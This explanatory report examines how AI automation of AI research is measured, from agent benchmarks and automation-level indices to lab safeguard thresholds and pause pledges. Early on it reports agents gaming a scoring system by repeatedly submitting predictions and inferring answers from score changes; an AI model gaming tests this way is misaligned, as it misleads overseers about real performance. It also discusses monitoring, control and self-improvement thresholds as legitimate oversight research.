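If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also doing a different job, tuning published methods to establish how well those methods work. Two people who had spent the week inventing new methods might have scored higher than 0.23. The agents' result is still impressive, because most existing methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap, but the two numbers don't measure how much better an agent is than a researcher at the same work.

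Wen and colleagues also helped the agents by giving each one a different broad direction to explore, and the agents shared their findings and code. Another team of nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few similar ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played, but this result suggests that it was an important one. However, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps did worse than those that could plan their own work.

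It may also have helped that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They couldn't see the correct answers, but the scores let them use the test as practice material. Some trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Some changed one prediction at a time and deduced the correct answer from the change in score. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the test resistant to such tricks but had not predicted these.

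Wen and colleagues therefore tried the agents' methods on other sets of questions, in mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. They then applied one of the stronger methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and gained half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they used the method badly, but also say that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work on. The experiment is good evidence that agents can discover methods when they have an automatic score, but weak evidence that those methods will be useful in a full-sized system.

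In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents several scores to improve at once. The agents had to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception or flattery, while largely preserving its general ability. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the targeted behaviour. Anthropic cautions that such tests only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

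### Choosing the next step

Researchers can use an automatic score to compare two finished experiments, but not to choose which experiment to run next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make that choice, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, such as pursuing the wrong explanation for a crash. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had made the better choice.

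Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions beat the researcher's choices 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's did so 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

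The overall result depends on how often researchers go wrong. With win rates of 64 per cent at detours and 20 per cent at strong moves, Mythos Preview would win more than half the time overall only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all moments. Real sessions also contain many ordinary decisions that belong to neither group. The increase from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure, because both models faced the same moments. But nobody carried out the suggestions, so even this increase measures only whether they looked better to a Claude judge with hindsight.

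### Unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a whole research question and no score to improve. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, powerful computers for its experiments and web access. It worked in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can run models from different companies. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

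They rejected both. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), one paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault a person had to fix was a bug in OpenClaw. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis et al. also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

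The agents did badly once those ideas ran into difficulty. For one question, the agent had to design a method for detecting when new data made TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, less accurate. It had to do this without the correct answers for that data.

1. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours, after small experiments with artificial changes to the data.
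2. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that signals from inside the model couldn't improve such an alarm.
3. AI reviewers repeatedly rated its drafts "weak reject". It responded by adding qualifications and narrowing its claims, and did not go back to look for a new approach.
4. It finished with 59 per cent of its model budget unspent.

Viet Nguyen, the original paper's lead author, objected that the failure of a few signals doesn't show that no signal would work. The agent had also built an alarm that used only the model's predictions and beat two existing methods on artificial changes. But the alarm's score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The other agent, which studied whether developers can adjust a language model's personality traits, planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method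 after five hours.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the model or scaffold had caused the weaknesses in the first agent's paper. The new agent's paper had much the same weaknesses. This agent used real examples of changed data, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and left too little to test its best idea properly.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced the design or the interpretation. They published their reviews so that others could check them. The reviews criticize the papers for faults that a reader without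 a rival theory could verify, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions that don't follow from the results.

The study also leaves open whether the agents did worse than a person would have in the same time. The original authors had worked for months, and no researcher was given six days to answer the same questions. The agents fell short of publishable work, but many good researchers would also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in a week. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because neither of the main agents used the resources it had.

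Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to reviewers who don't know where the papers came from. The AI Scientist-v2 system wrote three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues regard such acceptances as weak evidence, partly because reviewers disagree so much. They cite experiments at NeurIPS suggesting that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes, which again shows peak rather than typical performance.

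### Which parts of research the comparisons cover

| Comparison | What people had settled beforehand | What the agent had to do | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench and Anthropic's speed-up test | Problem, starting solution, score | Improve the solution | Experts on the same task |
| CORE-Bench | Question, method, code | Run the code and read the results | People with and without an agent |
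| PaperBench | Question, method | Write the code and run the experiments | Machine-learning PhDs |
| ResearchGym | Problem, data, score | Find a method and test it | The published method |
| Weak-to-strong study | Problem, broad directions, score | Find methods and test them | Two researchers tuning older methods |
| Anthropic's next-step test | Problem, work so far | Suggest one step | The researcher's own choice |
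| Kirgis and colleagues | Question | Everything from first ideas to finished paper | Review by the original authors |

People chose the research problem in all of these comparisons, so none of them tests whether an agent can decide what is worth studying. Anthropic describes this as one of the areas where people still have an advantage.

The weak-to-strong study and the study by Kirgis and colleagues are the most useful pair to compare because they gave agents similar amounts of time but reached opposite results. The choice of model doesn't easily explain the difference, since the successful agents ran Opus 4.6 and the unsuccessful ones ran the later Opus 4.8. Spending is a more plausible explanation, because the successful team spent several times as much, but the unsuccessful agents left more than half of their model budgets unused. The most likely explanation is that the successful agents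 had a reliable score, so they could tell at once when an approach had failed and try another. The unsuccessful agents, which worked on unpublished questions, had only written reviews that mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and they treated both alike.

Better automatic reviewers might therefore help agents as much as better models would. In the unpublished-question study, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing the reviewers' accuracy would require good papers as well as bad ones.

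Researchers disagree about how much open-ended judgement matters to AI progress. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of the work at leading laboratories is of that kind. If most of it is, agents could speed up AI development considerably even if they still could not write an acceptable paper on their own.

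## Levels of automation in AI research

To measure how much of its research has been taken over by agents, a laboratory needs a list of research tasks and a way to rate AI's part in each. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published both in June 2026. Within three months, OpenAI was using the list to sort its agents' work, and Anthropic was using the ratings to report that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's research and development.

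### Epoch AI's tasks and ratings

Economists usually study automation by splitting jobs into tasks. For the American economy, they use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why the database is little help with AI research. The first task O\*NET lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost anything an AI engineer does.

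Epoch's own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) summarises as follows:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the service that delivers models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and other people's work.
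- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Epoch split a task whenever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times. It went into more detail on tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about them most.

It then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far it thinks current AI automates the work. Epoch uses plain numbers for the levels, and Anthropic's index labels the same levels AL0 to AL5. The last column below applies the definitions to the job of monitoring a training run and fixing problems.

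| Level | Epoch AI's definition | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the charts and fixes every fault |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, but doesn't change how the work is done or who does it | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the errors, and the engineer checks it |
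| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | An agent investigates each fault the engineer points out, and the engineer chooses the repair |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, an agent finds the faults and prepares repairs for approval |
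| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent finds the faults, repairs them and restarts the run |

The lower levels measure how much AI helps, while the upper ones describe how people and AI divide the work. An agent that writes a daily summary nobody reads therefore fits both AL5, because it works without human involvement, and AL0, because it adds nothing.

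Epoch calls its ratings "quite subjective" and hopes that better ones could eventually reveal a trend to extrapolate. One obstacle is that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply. Some tasks, such as writing memos to share findings, might disappear because AI systems could have other ways to share what they learn. Epoch also acknowledges that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, which its list would miss.

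### Anthropic's index

Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models rated less than 1 per cent of the work at AL4 in February and 26 per cent in August. In August they rated more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

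Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "collaborates" on about 90 per cent of the work. This includes the 26 per cent that Claude drives, so at least 64 per cent of the work was at AL3. A reader could easily mistake the two figures for separate groups. Anthropic was right to report shares rather than an average level, because the levels are ordinal.

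A share still depends on how the company weights different pieces of work, which neither Mint nor Ghaffary reports. Suppose that in one week an agent leads eight one-hour bug fixes and collaborates on two 16-hour designs. It has led 80 per cent of the tasks, but they account for only 20 per cent of the hours. Weighting tasks by the hours people now spend on them would cause a further problem, because a task would count for less as agents saved time on it.

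Because so much of the work is at AL3, the result is also sensitive to where the line between AL3 and AL4 is drawn. An engineer who approves an agent's plan and corrects it twice could be directing the agent closely (AL3) or supervising it (AL4). If much of the work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement in the agents could have moved a quarter of it to AL4.

Because Claude is the rater, the ratings may give AI too much credit. If 20 per cent of the work were really at AL4 and 72 per cent at AL3, a rater that mistook one AL3 item in ten for AL4 would report an AL4 share of about 27 per cent. But the same error should have affected February's ratings too. If half of the work was already at AL3 then, the rater would have put 5 per cent at AL4, and Anthropic's figure was below 1 per cent. A constant error rate therefore can't explain most of the rise.

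A change in the rater or in the records could explain more of the difference between the two months. As agents do more of the work, they also write more of the documents about it, and an agent's account of a joint project may leave out the conversation in which an engineer steered it away from a mistake. Anthropic could check for both problems by having one model rate the work from both months, and by asking the people who did a sample of the work to rate it without seeing the model's answer. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-made work and the lack of a standard method.

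Anthropic's description of AL5 is stricter than Epoch's. In Mint's account, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. That work spans several of Epoch's categories. An agent that only monitored training runs might never reach Anthropic's AL5, even if it needed no help, but Epoch could rate that task 5. The finding of no work at AL5 therefore doesn't show how many narrow tasks Claude already does alone.

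thezvi's blog post about recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend. In that extrapolation, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the work agents already lead. The previous section's comparisons suggest it is harder, since agents did much better at improving code against a score than at answering an open research question.

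### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a target instead of defining a scale. In autumn 2025 it announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it said it had one. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

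As Fortune (2026) noted, OpenAI reached the goal by its own metrics. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much direction the system may need. A system could meet it at AL3, where a researcher makes the decisions at each stage, or at AL4, where a researcher only corrects and approves.

OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks give some idea of how much direction the agents get. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for both shorter and longer tasks. However, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is compatible with the definition, which allows for human direction, but those tasks are shorter than the few days it mentions.

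A researcher may have intervened to rescue a failing attempt, or because they changed their mind about the format of a chart. Without a count of each kind of intervention, readers can't tell how many of these tasks the agents would have finished alone. The classifier's results also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. More of those are probably open-ended research than routine coding, so the success rates may describe the easier part of the work.

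OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output using Epoch's task list. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August the agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which gives little weight to decisions, even though a sentence that cancels a project may matter more than thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI states separately that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system, so the small share for planning seems to reflect how little of it the agents do.

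### Agent hours, code and research output

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every one of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent labour than human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers.

Agent hours measure how long agents run, so they don't show that agents now do three-quarters of OpenAI's research. Four agents that try the same idea for a day add four agent-workdays, and so does one agent that spends four working days watching a log file that never changes. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar for eight hours in the ResearchGym study. The ratio also doesn't account for how much faster agents write code, which can make an hour of agent time worth more than an hour of a person's.

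A different weakness of code share is that it can rise without research speeding up. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But if a team writes 100 lines a day by hand and adds an agent that writes 400 lines of extra tests a day, the agent's share is 80 per cent even though the people write as much as before. Whether the team's research goes faster depends on whether anyone needed the tests.

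Task success rates measure useful work more directly, but they depend on what people choose to delegate. As researchers come to trust their agents more, they may give them harder tasks, so the overall success rate can stay flat even while the agents improve. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by comparing tasks of similar length. Success rates on individual tasks also don't measure whether the project as a whole turned out to be a good idea.

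Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, and it expects overall progress to lag behind all these metrics.

In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what an increase in code implies for research. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. One of his models is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for work that combines two inputs:

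research output = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of their time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is one half and C rises eightfold while N stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves.

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every result instead needed a fixed amount of each, a researcher who used to spend four hours a day coding and four on other work could, with instant code, spend all eight on the other work. That would double the number of results, which would need only twice as much code. If the amount of code increased eightfold, the rest would go unused unless AI had also made the other work faster.

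Kwa's estimate also holds only if each new line is worth as much as an old one. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but a second person did not.

### Why the slowest work limits the whole

Agents can automate nine of a project's ten tasks and still make the project only about twice as fast. Suppose nine tasks, such as writing code and plotting results, take 60 hours in total, and the tenth, a training run, takes 40. If agents make the nine tasks ten times faster, the project takes 46 hours instead of 100, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the nine tasks took no time, the training run would still take 40 hours, so the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

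The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the faster tasks took and s is how many times faster they have become. In the example, p is 0.6 and s is 10. Researchers can fill the 40-hour wait by starting a second project, but that helps only if they have spare computers to run it on.

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human code review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Adding more coding agents then mainly lengthens the review queue. The company could hire reviewers, let agents do some of the reviewing, or merge code that nobody has read closely. The last two options would raise its level of automation, but people would know less about the systems they are building.

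OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Troubleshooting is one bottleneck that has eased. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

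*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* distinguishes faster research labour from faster research progress. It defines AI as accelerating research labour fivefold if the AI is as useful to a company as having all its employees work five times faster. Research wouldn't necessarily progress five times faster, because it doesn't depend only on labour. Researchers would be ready for the next experiment much sooner but would have no more computers to run it on.

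### Staff surveys and other evidence

Companies have also asked their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report, which assessed the danger from automated research for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It had doubts about the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic framed them, and its own earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

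METR's other objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR kept this objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the Amdahl example, the project already runs at more than twice its old speed while people still do, or at least wait for, one of the ten tasks, and a company that watched only for AL5 would not detect the change.

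A METR survey (2026) illustrates the difficulty with self-reports. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they were thinking of its earlier findings that people's sense of how AI affects their productivity differs from the measured effect. If knowing about this bias lowers people's answers, the other groups' answers are probably too high.

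A controlled experiment would avoid the bias, but it has become hard to run. METR (2026) started one in August 2025, with more software developers than in its earlier work, and later judged the results unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part without AI. Those who refuse are likely to gain the most from AI, so leaving them out makes the average speed-up look smaller. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

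Chan and colleagues propose measures that don't rely on researchers' estimates of their own speed. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people. It should rise as agents replace labour, but it also rises when a company trains a bigger model. Another is how researchers divide their time. If they go from spending one hour a day reviewing code to spending four, review is the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues would also count incidents in which an AI system subverts the work or its overseers, since faster research is more dangerous if people can no longer check it.

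*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups indicators of automation in AI research into measures of broad capability, benchmarks for AI research in particular, and signs of automation inside companies. Outsiders can collect the first two for any model they can use, but they depend on each company's disclosures for the third. OpenAI now argues that the law should require AI companies to track their progress publicly.

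### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

METR got a much closer look at Anthropic, working with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to data on unreleased models, computing and staff, and it interviewed about 15 employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

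METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on an index of combined benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

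METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that estimate is correct, the use of AI would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Most of that speed-up came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, which is consistent with an index in which over 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or AL4 and none is at AL5.

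Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Both figures could still be right, because by Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up in work that used to take 55 per cent of the time makes all the work about twice as fast.

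METR acknowledges limits in the benchmark index. Its tasks have easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress for a strong model as for a weak one. METR's estimate is higher than an earlier one of 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

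METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Thezvi points out that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so readers can't see which ones METR considered most likely to limit progress.

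Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR could disclose how much access it had and which findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers have to take those findings on trust.

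## Levels that trigger safeguards

A level becomes a rule when somebody attaches a consequence to it, usually that certain safeguards must be in place if a system reaches that level. AL4 on Epoch AI's scale only describes work that AI leads and a person supervises. A laboratory could turn it into a rule by requiring that once agents lead the work on its training code, an engineer must read every change before the code runs.

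A rule that ties safeguards to a capability level needs things that a scale of levels does not, including a test, a list of safeguards, a deadline and someone to decide whether the system has reached the level. The deadline matters because if the safeguards are due only before release, the laboratory may train a dangerous model and use it internally without them.

A rule also gives the raters a reason to want a particular answer. Anthropic lost nothing by reporting that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research and development. If any share above 25 per cent obliged the company to stop training, it would have a large financial stake in exactly where the line between AL3 and AL4 fell.

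### Thresholds for AI that improves AI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which AI could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for those that could create a new kind. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

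| Level | Threshold for self-improvement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High | "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| Critical, leading indicator | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
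| Critical, lagging indicator | A "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same |

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then ask for deeper studies, such as trials by outside experts. The group weighs all the evidence, without treating any score as decisive, and makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

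The High threshold leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. By August 2026, agents were working enough hours to count as more than one assistant per OpenAI researcher, on average. It is harder to judge whether those assistants were as useful as a good mid-career engineer, and the framework has no formula for doing so.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold's lagging indicator would trigger too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That estimate assumes that "several months" means about seven, which at five times the 2024 rate would produce 35 months of progress. Three months would produce 15. The critique also objects that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement, and that self-improvement was the only area of the framework in which no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5.

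The leading indicator could trigger earlier, but only if OpenAI can recognise when it has a superhuman research scientist. The critique's alternative is to halt when an agent's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. That threshold would be more precise, but nobody can yet measure a time horizon that long. Two working months are about 334 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

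Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a twofold acceleration as its threshold, while OpenAI uses a fivefold one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Testing this requires the earlier and current rates of progress, and an estimate of how much of the difference is due to AI. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If bigger computers account for 4 of the extra points, AI has raised the rate only from 10 to 16, and the company is below the twofold threshold.

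Anthropic reached different conclusions about one model and about the company as a whole, and Zinner points out that both can be true. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it declared in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

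A level defined by the pace of research doesn't fit well in a system card, because the card describes one model, while the pace depends on all the models a company uses, along with its staff and computers. For example, five successive models that each make research 15 per cent faster would together double its pace (1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01), though none would do so alone.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also treats the ability to do AI research autonomously as a threshold, according to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Feng and colleagues criticise the versions of DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks they examined for using thresholds based only on whether an agent can complete a task by itself. An agent that can earn money without help would cross such a threshold, while one that fails until a user clicks "approve" would not, even though the two are about equally dangerous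 if users approve without looking.

A rule also needs a standard for the safeguards. OpenAI requires that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, supports the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Two people could agree that a model is High and still disagree about whether OpenAI may release it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again.

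### The pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, in version 3.0 of its policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Besides the commercial argument for this change, there is a safety argument that if the more careful of two evenly matched developers stops, the less careful one takes the lead.

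In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One is that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing costly things the company had done for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Thezvi agrees that they were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act.

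Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety. It doesn't show what the company will do when a model reaches a particular level, as the pledge was meant to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Without the pledge, outsiders have to rely more on Anthropic's willingness to do so.

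Later in the year, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. One goal, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal system by 1 January 2027 that could find as many ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic completed it in October. Unlike a conditional rule, a dated goal keeps the same deadline even if models become dangerous sooner than expected.

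OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits how far one company can relax its safeguards, but if several companies adopted the same exception, each could still lower its safeguards close to the level of the least careful one.

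### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its then unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, so it required all work on the model to move to more secure research environments. OpenAI later published figures on the computing it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. In the week after the restriction, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

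From these percentages we can work out that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent:

| Processors, if the total beforehand was 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The data cover one kind of work at one company for one week, soon after other restrictions that followed a security incident in July. Some of the computing might have moved to other models anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, but adds that researchers reported finding other uses for computers they could no longer use for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the restriction was inside a company that wanted it to work.

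Whether the restriction worked depends on its purpose. A Critical rating for cybersecurity concerns a model that could break into well-protected systems. The restriction moved the model somewhere safer, which reduces that danger even if every spare processor goes to a weaker model. Using the processors that way would be a failure only if the restriction had been meant to slow research down.

Thresholds for self-improvement are meant, at least in part, to limit the pace of research, because the danger is that it will move too fast for people to oversee. If a developer restricts only the model that crosses such a threshold, its researchers can carry on with other models. How much this slows them depends on how much better the restricted model was, which the OpenAI data don't show because they measure computing rather than progress. A rule would limit the pace better if it covered the company's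 total computing for frontier research or its measured rate of progress.

Anthropic's newest restriction has a similar gap. In November 2026, the company adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company goes without only the new model's added capability for those two weeks. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

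Work can also move between companies. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the competitive disadvantage when it proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold, the first of which would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

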